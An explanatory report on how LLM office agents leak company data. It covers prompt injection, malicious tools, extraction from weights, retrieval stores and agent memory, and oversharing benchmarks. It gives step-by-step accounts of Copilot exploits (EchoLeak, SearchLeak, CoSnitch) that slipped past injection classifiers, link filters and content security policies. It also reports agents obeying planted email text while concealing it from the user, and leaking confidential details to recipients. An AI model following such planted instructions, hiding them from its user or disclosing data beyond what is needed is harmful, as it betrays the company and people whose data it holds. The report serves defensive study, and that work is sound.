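# How LLM Office Agents Leak Company Data Through Extraction Attacks and Untrusted Tools

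## Office agents and the ways company data can leave them

An office agent is a large language model that has access to a company's mail, files or customer records and can act through tools. A tool is any outside program or service the agent can call, such as a web search, a mail sender or a database. Employees use these agents to find documents, draft replies and keep records up to date. The access agents need for this work also gives thieves a new way to exfiltrate data, or get it out of the company.

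The survey *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such theft in an imagined virtual town full of agents. An employee agent in the town's office manages documents and handles sensitive information. An attacker recommends a third-party tool to an office worker. The tool processes data quickly but also leaks it, and the staff later discover that their client list and other confidential data have got out. The survey names financial statements and customers' private data as the likely losses, and espionage or extortion as the likely uses. It adds that a data extraction attack, an attempt to make the agent itself reveal what it holds, could expose the same records.

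He and colleagues invented this case and ran no experiment on it. It depends on several claims that need separate evidence, including that staff would adopt a tool on a stranger's recommendation and that thieves can make money from a client list. Enough real breaches and controlled experiments now exist to test each claim.

### What happens in one request

Suppose an employee in accounts asks the agent to list the customers with overdue invoices and email the list to the head of finance. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool.

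The context holds no invoices yet, so the software has to fetch them. This step, called retrieval, searches the company's store by keyword or by similarity of meaning and copies the best matches into the context. Microsoft calls it "grounding" in the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office agent built into Word, Outlook and the rest of the suite. According to Microsoft, Copilot takes the user's prompt, adds material from the company's Microsoft 365 data, and only then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. That material can come from documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* also describes a further layer, Work IQ, that draws on other business apps.

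The model then produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Some of that output can be a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. For the overdue invoices, the model might call a database and then the mail sender, with the finished list as the body of the message.

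A tool's output enters the same context as the employee's request, and whoever runs the tool receives everything the model puts into the call.

Many tools now reach agents through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server's author writes both the code and the description that the model reads when it chooses a tool. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) objected that the protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources, since an agent can then combine capabilities that nobody assessed together.

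A tool that works in an employee's mailbox or file store also needs access to that account. It often gets this through an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service act in a user's account at another without the password. The employee approves the connection once, and the token then usually works until it expires or somebody revokes it. In its common form, the token works for anyone who has a copy.

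### Why text in an email can steer the agent

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which text that a stranger typed into a web form ran as a command in the database behind it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the stranger's text separately from the command so that the database never treats it as one. Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can mark which part is the employee's request and which is a retrieved email, but the marks are also tokens, and how much they influence the model depends on its training.

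In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it, without ever accessing the system directly. Instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice or a web page would work equally well.

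AI companies try to train the missing boundary into their models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes teaching a model to prioritize instructions from its most trusted sources over those in, say, text it found online. Training of this general kind has greatly reduced the success rate of attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Willison reported that none of 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in an evaluation Anthropic had commissioned for its coding agent. However, those attempts drew on only 72 scenarios, so the success rate on new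 scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence.

Agents remain more vulnerable to attacks hidden in outside content than to attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed straight into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content the agent processed. The two sets of attacks differ, so the ratio between the rates means little, but a higher rate for hidden attacks is what one would expect if the model cannot reliably distinguish a document's text from instructions.

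Agents are more vulnerable in office work than the browser figures suggest. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from a security vendor, plants attacks in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Across its original 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. The rate was 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. It was also 10.0% for Opus 5, which had a perfect record in the browser scenarios. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the problem. Its simulated attackers also pursue ransomware and sabotage as well as theft, so these are not rates of data leakage. The Opus 5 result is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for a model's resistance. A failure rate of a few percent is tolerable for accidents but gives poor protection against an attacker who can keep sending emails.

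Researchers and developers disagree about whether training can ever close the gap. Willison's August report also quotes an Anthropic employee who wanted the title of the company's results to say that the whole problem had been defeated. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called it an "unresolved problem".

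### Whose permissions the agent uses

Hidden text would matter less if the agent could open very little data. Copilot can open only data that the signed-in user has permission to see, which Microsoft presents as a central safeguard. A junior clerk who lacks permission to see the board's papers, for example, cannot read them through the agent.

An access check gives no protection when an outside email steers a clerk's own agent. The agent requests the customer file under the clerk's name, and the check passes because the clerk is allowed to open that file. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has privileges the attacker lacks and the attacker gets it to use them on his behalf. Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an injection can do anything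 an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent in the finance department, that means reading the accounts and sending mail.

### Extraction attacks and untrusted tools

An office agent can leak company data through extraction, where an attacker gets the agent to reveal it, or by passing it to an untrusted tool during ordinary work.

"Data extraction" has an older, narrower meaning that still causes confusion. Researchers used it for recovering training data from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an early attack on GPT-2, summarised by He and colleagues, the attackers generated a large amount of text, ranked it by signs of memorisation and checked the top results by hand. They found personal details and pieces of code. He and colleagues use the term both ways. Their definition covers prompts and any sensitive information an attacker can draw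 out directly, but when they contrast extraction with a related attack, they describe it as targeting training data.

For an office agent, the wider meaning is the relevant one. Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on prompts, responses or the company data that Copilot retrieves, so a customer's invoices should not be in the model's weights. An attacker has to get them from the document store, the agent's memory of earlier sessions or the current context.

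*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious users, who talk to the model directly, from external attackers, who work only through the web pages, documents or tool results that the agent takes in. External attackers could use EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods on 5 December 2026, together called ReLeak. "Zero-click" means that the attack works without the victim making a mistake such as following a link.

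Some tools are built to steal data. A custom ChatGPT agent described by He and colleagues asked users for information and silently passed it to an outside server, and postmark-mcp, a mail tool on the real market, copied every message to its author. Attackers can also exploit legitimate tools. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can secretly change the functions behind a tool that users already trust, so a company's agent may be calling a version the company never vetted. An intruder can instead use the vendor's access without changing the tool's code. The breach at the hosting company Vercel came through an AI vendor with access to a company account.

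An attacker can also misuse a legitimate tool. A web search tool may do exactly what its maker promises while hidden text in a document leads the agent to put client data into the search request. The search tool is then an outbound channel, a path by which data from the agent can reach the outside, and the attack that uses it is an extraction attack. He et al. would group some of these cases with malicious tools, under "functional manipulation". A company choosing defences is better off treating them separately, because switching to a better-vetted search tool with the same features would not prevent the attack.

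### Willison's three conditions for theft

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the danger to a combination of three conditions that he calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate outward in a way that could carry data. When all three hold, the attacker's text can direct the agent to retrieve private data and send it out, but removing any one condition prevents this.

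An office agent tends to meet the first two conditions because its job involves reading company files and incoming mail. *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (Schneier, 2025) found all three in the agents of Notion 3.0, a workplace documents product, and called the combination "basically the point of AI agents". A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison points to an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

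The outward channel is usually the easiest to block, but it is easy to overlook one. Any web request can carry data out in its address, even a request that only loads an image. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, so when the user opened one, the request for the image could carry data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests but is not designed to keep injected text out. Willison welcomed it, but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection.

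The three conditions describe theft by planted text, but an agent that doesn't meet them can still leak data. If an employee asks the agent to mail the overdue invoices and the mail tool is malicious, the agent passes the invoices to the tool and the tool's author keeps a copy. This involves no injected text, and the model makes no error that better training could correct. Willison noted a similar limit in August 2026 when he considered Anthropic's clean test results. He imagined a software package with ordinary-looking set-up instructions and code that sends out everything it can read, and said he was not sure how any version of the company's safeguard could stop it.

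| How the data leaves | What the attacker controls | Must the agent follow planted text? | Outbound channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct questioning | Their own messages to the agent | No | The agent's reply |
| Indirect prompt injection | An email, document or web page that the agent reads | Yes | An honest tool, a link or an image address |
| Malicious tool | The tool's code | No | The tool itself |
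| Honest tool, taken over | The tool's code or server, or its OAuth tokens | No | The tool itself, or the attacker's own connection |

An attacker who steals a token can log in to the account and read it even when the agent isn't running. Attackers can also combine these methods. For example, a tool they control can return planted text along with its result, and that text can direct the agent to a legitimate tool with access to far more of the company's data.

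## Extracting records by questioning the agent

The simplest way to get data out of an office agent is to ask for it. The attacker might be an employee curious about colleagues' pay, a customer using a support chatbot, or a thief with a stolen password. These attackers have only an ordinary user's access, because they don't control any tools or plant hidden instructions.

The records attackers want can be in the model's weights if the company fine-tuned the model on its own files. More often, the records are in the retrieval store or in the agent's memory of earlier users.

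### Records in the model's weights

A model has memorised a passage of its training data in an extractable way if it can complete the passage word for word when given the beginning. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text, and counts a success only if the model's next 50 tokens match exactly.

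The attacker must already have half of the passage. This may be easier with company records, because invoices and contracts follow templates and an insider knows how they begin. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) also describes a looser "associative" attack, in which prompts about a person lead the model to produce more personal details about them.

Tests for memorisation can also produce false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises tests in which the prompt already contains the passage. Capable models reproduced passages from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as passages from inside it, because they were copying the prompt. A convincing test therefore needs a comparison with text the model never trained on.

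The attack on GPT-2 mentioned earlier, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2021, made extraction a research field. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attackers who could only query a model recovered hundreds of training passages verbatim, some of them rare and sensitive. Later studies found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and test procedures, so they don't show how likely a model is to have memorised any one document.

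The standard test also queries the model only once, but an attacker can repeat the question. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each independent attempt, the chance of it appearing at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Safeguards in commercial models don't always stop them from reciting training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after they had bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% of the book or less. A bestseller probably appears in training data far more often than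 a client list would, so these results are better evidence about safeguards than about how much of a company's data a model would memorise.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a case closer to the office one in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They added invented names, email addresses, cities and dates of birth to real medical and legal questions from online forums, and tuned models on the resulting conversations. They then tried to recover the details of a named person. Their method ranks candidate answers by how much their probability under the model rises when the prompt names the person. This lowers the rank of answers that are merely common, such as large cities.

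Given only a name from the medical data, a tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters produced the right email address among its top 50 candidates 15.9% of the time. Tuning roughly doubled the success rate, which was already 7.9% because people's addresses often resemble their names. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tuning raised the rate from 5.5% to 13.2%. The models almost never revealed dates of birth. The leak grew with model size. When the models were given a summary of the person's medical problem, tuning raised the success rate among the top five candidates by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 for one twice as large.

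This attack needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Developers can often get these through a programming interface, but a chat window doesn't normally show them, so an employee using a finished office agent would find this attack harder than these figures suggest.

One defence is to remove personal details from the data before tuning. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Microsoft's Presidio, a program that replaces details such as names and addresses with placeholders. It missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. The tuned model also learned to write placeholders, and on medical tasks that legitimately required personal details, only 64.3% of its responses were free of placeholders.

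### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what the weights can reveal about any one record. The usual method caps how much each record can influence training and adds random noise. Let M be the training procedure, D the company's data, and D′ the same data with one record removed or added. Let S be any set of possible outcomes, such as all the trained models that would answer some question with a particular customer's account number. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

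Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the two probabilities must be close, so the presence of the record makes little difference. The term δ allows a probability to exceed that limit by a small amount.

If δ = 0 and ε = 1, adding a customer's record to the training data can multiply the chance that the model reveals her account number by at most e, or about 2.72. A 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it by a lucky guess could therefore rise to at most 2.72 in 10,000.

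Now suppose she appears in five records, such as invoices. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so covering all five means applying it five times. Each step can multiply the probability by up to e, for a total of e^5, or about 148. The limit is now 148 in 10,000, or about 1.5%. If the starting probability were 1%, the guarantee would place almost no limit on the final probability. Any δ above zero also grows, by a factor of about 86 in this example.

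These are upper limits, and actual leaks may be much smaller. But a company that quotes ε should say whether it applies to a record or to a customer. It can protect whole customers by defining D′ as the data with all of one customer's records removed, which generally takes more noise. Furukawa and Oprea note that earlier work found a substantial loss of usefulness at the privacy levels needed to protect personal details. The guarantee also covers only the trained model, not an invoice that the agent fetches from a store and places in its context.

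### Records in the retrieval store

Many companies keep their records out of the model's weights and let the agent look them up. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, found that adding retrieved documents reduces leaks of training data. They used GPT-Neo, a small open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. When they gave it the beginnings of 1,000 training examples, it closely reproduced the continuation in 213 cases. When they also gave it retrieved documents from other sources, it did so in 33 to 70 cases, depending on the document store.

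The risk is instead in the store of documents that the system searches. Zeng and colleagues built one store from 500,000 Enron emails and another from 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent each system 250 prompts, each containing text to steer the search and a request to repeat whatever it found. The system fetched two documents per prompt, so it could fetch at most 500. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Enron store, it fetched 452 different emails, and the model produced 208 distinct outputs that closely resembled stored text. When the researchers targeted personal details such as phone numbers, 250 prompts extracted 205 of them.

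An attacker who wants one customer's phone number may need only a few questions. Copying a whole data store takes longer, since even 452 emails are less than 0.1% of the Enron collection. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly an attacker can copy a store's contents from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own files. In March 2024, its attack extracted stored text from all 25 GPTs tested, including some for finance and law, with no more than two queries each.

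With 100 queries, Qi and colleagues recovered about 32,000 words (42%) of a 77,000-word book from one custom GPT, and roughly 50,000 words (3%) of a 1,569,000-word collection from another. In both cases, they had the custom GPT suggest the questions. For the book, they knew the title and asked for questions on every chapter, but for the collection they needed no prior knowledge of the files.

Among the open models that Qi and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to copy their context more faithfully, and instruction-tuned models copied far more than their untuned versions. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may refuse more of these requests. But refusing only the harmful requests is difficult, because employees constantly ask office agents to quote and summarise retrieved documents, and a request for a colleague's salary letter can have the same wording as a request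 for one's own.

Later attacks use better questions and explore the store more thoroughly. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which extends extraction to stores that hold more than text, criticises earlier work for using a fixed list of queries regardless of what the attacker had already found.

Zeng and colleagues also tried changing how the system retrieves documents. Reordering the documents by relevance barely reduced leaks. When a second model summarised them first, untargeted leaks fell by about half, but this helped little against targeted attacks, because a good summary keeps the details the attacker asked about. With summaries, targeted attacks even extracted more personal details from the Enron store.

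A relevance threshold, which returns only documents sufficiently similar to the question, reduced leaks, but a strict threshold made the answers worse. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared six attacks under four defences and found that thresholds filtered out fewer queries from attacks that tailored their questions to the subject of the store, as an employee who knows the business would naturally do.

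### Records in the agent's memory

Some agents save earlier requests and their solutions, and retrieve similar ones as examples when a new request arrives. If several people use the same agent, one person's request can cause it to retrieve another person's saved request into its context.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack on this kind of memory. The researchers tested it on an agent that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records and on one that shops online. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 200 earlier requests in memory. The attackers could only send prompts, and knew only roughly what each agent was for. With 30 prompts they recovered 50 of the stored requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

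The models revealed nearly every record that was retrieved. The 30 prompts had brought 55 different records into the hospital agent's context and 27 into the shopping agent's. The attackers didn't get more because many prompts retrieved the same records. With 50 prompts, they recovered more than 30% of the memory when the agent matched requests by spelling, and more than 10% when it matched them by meaning.

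The prompts had to suit the agent. The shopping agent acts by searching and clicking on a website, so a plain request for text often failed. When the prompts no longer specified an output format that fitted the agent's normal work, the number of recovered requests fell from 26 to 6.

Both test agents stored all users' requests in a single memory, and the researchers acknowledge that separating users would limit the attack. A company can give each employee a separate memory, or label every record with its owner and search only the current user's records. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies agents that already separate users. Its attack relies on the victim's own agent calling a malicious tool, which is much harder to arrange than a conversation.

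### Why access checks stop more than instructions

Developers can use the standing instructions to tell an agent to keep information secret. When Qi and colleagues told a Llama 3 model not to repeat anything from the context, the share of the original text that they could reconstruct fell only from 88.88% to 87.57%. A technical change that separated the standing instructions from the documents and the user's question reduced the share to 58.03%, and combining the two defenses reduced it to 52.34%.

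Instructing the model to keep a secret does little because the secret is already in its context. The model has to weigh the developer's text against the attacker's and recognise every form a request for the secret might take, such as a translation, a summary or a series of yes-or-no questions.

An access check before retrieval is ordinary code that runs before the model sees anything and limits the search to documents the user may open. A prompt can change what the search looks for, but it cannot change which documents are permitted. If the salary file never enters the context and was never in the training data, the model has nothing to copy. None of these studies compared access checks with instructions directly, so the case for checks rests mainly on this reasoning. The MEXTRA results fit it well, since the attackers extracted almost all the records that retrieval supplied and no others.

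The check has to use that person's permissions, as Copilot does. If the agent searches through a single account that can read every file, and the developer relies on the model to restrict what each user can see, there is no real check. Copies of documents need the same protection as the originals. Retrieval systems often convert documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and store them in a separate database. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) relays OWASP's warning that when several users or applications share such a database, weak access control can let one retrieve another's data.

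Masking can help when someone needs a document but not every detail in it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, points out that masking names in the database gives the earliest protection but can break searches that depend on those names. The system may then have to mask details after retrieval, before the text reaches the model.

Per-user permissions can't protect records that a model has learned through tuning, because everyone who uses the model uses the same weights. That is a good reason to keep customer records in a data store instead of training the model on them.

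### What leaks when nobody is attacking

An access check can confirm that an employee is entitled to data, but the agent can still put that data in a message to someone who isn't. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to negotiate a software renewal. The agent correctly gave usage figures and competitors' prices to the vendor, but it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase its need for licences.

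The test comes from *CI-Work*, a benchmark that Fu, Qin and colleagues at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology published in April 2026. "CI" stands for contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a company can properly share an employee's salary with its payroll department, but not with a supplier.

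Each of the 125 tasks has a sender, a recipient and a message to write. The agent can retrieve an essential set of material, which the recipient needs, and a sensitive set, which is related but should not be shared with the recipient. In one task, a data scientist asks the agent to email the head of department to request a larger computing budget. Usage statistics and a cost-benefit analysis are essential, while the time the team spent playing video games while the system was down is sensitive.

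The standard version has four items of each kind per task, or 1,000 in all. Legal, personnel and financial records make up about half of the sensitive items. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simulates the company's email, chat and calendar, and can mix sensitive details with harmless text, as real meeting notes do. The same model then judges which items reached the final message. Fu and colleagues report the share of sensitive items disclosed, the share of tasks with at least one disclosure, and the share of essential items conveyed.

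| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Tasks with a disclosure | Essential items conveyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
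| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

Even GPT-5 disclosed something it shouldn't have in more than a quarter of tasks. Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders. In Fu and colleagues' breakdown by type of record, Grok-3 disclosed 23% of the sensitive financial items and 23% of the customer items.

To check the benchmark, three office workers labelled the items in 25 tasks without seeing the official labels. They agreed with those labels 82.5% to 95.0% of the time, so some of the "leaks" are disclosures that a reasonable employee might have made. The judging model, however, tended to undercount disclosures. In 38 of its 43 disagreements with the majority of the human reviewers, it had missed one. All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better or worse.

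Fu and colleagues conclude that agents that convey more of the essential material also tend to leak more. The correlation is 0.40 across the nine models and five directions of communication, but the two DeepSeek models account for most of it, which weakens the evidence. They convey much less than the others and also leak little. Without them, the correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.1. GPT-4.1 conveyed 99.5% of the essential items in messages to outsiders while disclosing only 2.4% of the sensitive ones.

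Experiments that change one thing at a time support the conclusion better. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions conveyed more of the essential information but also leaked more sensitive information. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models leak less because they overlook sensitive details in long documents. Lengthening the retrieved documents also made GPT-5 convey more and leak more. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of tasks with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of essential items conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item gave similar protection and kept the share of essential items conveyed slightly higher, at 84.9%.

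Some changes made both results worse, so the trade-off does not always hold. When users asked GPT-5 to be thorough, it leaked more and conveyed less. When they listed the information it should draw on, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. However, the published example of such a request tells the agent to mention a delayed promotion and a confidential personnel case, so an agent that breaks a privacy norm by complying is also doing what its user asked.

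Fu told LeadDev that "we cannot just trust the model itself" and recommended filtering by role before data reaches the model. For this kind of leak, the filter has to account for the recipient as well as the person asking. In the renewal task, it would leave the acquisition plan out of the context because the vendor isn't allowed to see it, even though the employee is.

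## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the emails that made it leak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to an attacker. They called the attack EchoLeak and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and on 3 December 2026 the same team disclosed three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Both disclosures involve the same product, researchers and starting point for the attacker, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of Copilot's defences over time.

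### How one email got past Copilot's safeguards

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the first attack from Aim's account. The attacker is outside the company, cannot log in to Copilot, and can only send an employee a message. The employee has Copilot switched on and sometimes asks it for ordinary things, such as a summary of recent mail.

The email first had to reach the inbox. It contained no malware and read like normal business correspondence, so a spam filter was unlikely to block it. It stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that it seemed relevant to. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents and placed them all in the same context.

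The access check correctly passed at this stage because the employee had permission to read the email. An agent that ignored all outside mail would be of little use to anyone who deals with customers. Reddy and Gujral still count the step as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, because it put a stranger's text next to confidential files. The attack was zero-click, meaning the employee never had to open the email or click on anything, but someone did have to ask Copilot something that brought the email up.

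Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check incoming content for planted instructions, which it calls cross-prompt injection attempts, or XPIA. The classifier would have flagged a message that openly told Copilot to disregard its instructions, but it let through the email from Aim's researchers, which they had phrased as a request to the human reader. The model then did as the email asked and, as the researchers intended, left the email out of its answer, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced it.

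Any such classifier is hard to make accurate for business email, which consists largely of requests, many of them for documents. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the writer wanted a colleague or a machine to carry it out. Making the classifier stricter also causes it to flag more legitimate messages. If a company received 100,000 emails a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, Copilot would overlook 100 legitimate messages a day, some of them from customers.

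Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attackers used web addresses to get the data out. An address can contain almost any text, and a web server normally records every address requested from it, even if no such page exists. If Copilot puts a client's name in a link to the attacker's server, anyone who follows the link sends the name to the attacker.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and its software removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple markup language with more than one notation for links, and the filter recognised the usual notation but missed another. Such a filter has to cover every notation that the program displaying the answer accepts, because an attacker needs only one that it misses.

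Stealing data through a link required the employee to click it, but an image needed no click because browsers load images automatically when they display a page. When Copilot's answer contained an image with the data in its address, the employee's browser requested that address immediately. At most, the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

The last safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material for a page. It blocked requests to unknown servers, so Aim's researchers looked for a permitted server that would make the request for them. They found one in Microsoft Teams, which has a service that fetches web addresses to create previews. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The policy couldn't block that second request because it controls only the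 requests the browser makes.

Microsoft started repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix in May, about four months after Aim's report. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's context in some situations, though its answers may then miss relevant mail.

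On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, and pointed out that it met his three conditions for theft. EchoLeak added a way past each of Copilot's safeguards in turn. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production AI system.

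### Links that carried the attacker's request

*SearchLeak* (2026), the next major disclosure, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June, describes an attack that started with a link instead of an email. The victim only had to click once on a link to Microsoft's own website. The link's address contained text for the search box of Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. Copilot treated the text as a prompt and carried it out. Software that blocks suspicious links was unlikely to stop this one because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain.

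EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a retrieved document, but SearchLeak's arrived in the place reserved for the user's request, so the model processed them as if the employee had typed them. Training a model to distrust documents would therefore not have prevented SearchLeak.

The other two weaknesses resembled EchoLeak's. Copilot's software neutralised dangerous formatting by turning it into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already loaded the image by then. The content security policy failed in the same way as before, but through Bing instead of Teams. The policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from an address supplied to it.

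An attacker could use this route to reach anything the employee could open, including emails, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Varonis says the data exposed could include salary information and acquisition plans. Its demonstration extracted the subject line of an email, and subject lines sometimes contain the one-time codes that protect other accounts.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis described the attack. It states that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw, that users need to take no action, and that nobody is known to have exploited it. Microsoft rates the flaw critical, but The Next Web noted that it scored only 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is that low because the attacker could read data but not alter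 it, and needed the victim to click. The flaw would have scored 7.5 if no click had been required.

Varonis also found CoSnitch, which Microsoft disclosed on 18 August. Microsoft lists the affected product as Copilot Web, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so CoSnitch is weaker evidence about the office product's defences. It could still expose company data if an employee had connected a work account. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, opening one link was enough to run the attacker's prompt, which could then make Copilot query the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive. Copilot sent the results out using its built-in ability to fetch web addresses, so the attack didn't need an image.

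CoSnitch could also affect later conversations. If Copilot summarised a web page that the attacker had prepared, instructions on the page could enter its permanent memory. The United Nations University warned its users that such entries survived sign-outs, a switch to another device and even a password change, the usual response to a compromised account. Only a manual review of Copilot's memory would reliably remove them, it said.

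Microsoft 365 Copilot has had memory flaws as well. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the write-up of a talk in Singapore, covers vulnerabilities in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. It describes one attack that combines persistence in memory with exfiltration, and another that sends data out through a web page preview. Microsoft has patched these vulnerabilities too.

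According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the researchers behind CoSnitch made progress by repeatedly asking Copilot questions about itself. Microsoft credits three people with reporting the flaw: one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. They may have worked separately. If so, several people found the flaw within the same few months, and a criminal could have found it too.

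Images can also leak data when they load outside a chat page, as in the emails used in the Copilot Cowork flaw mentioned earlier. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the employee to open a message, but the message came from their own agent, which few people would think to distrust.

### Three more ways out in ReLeak

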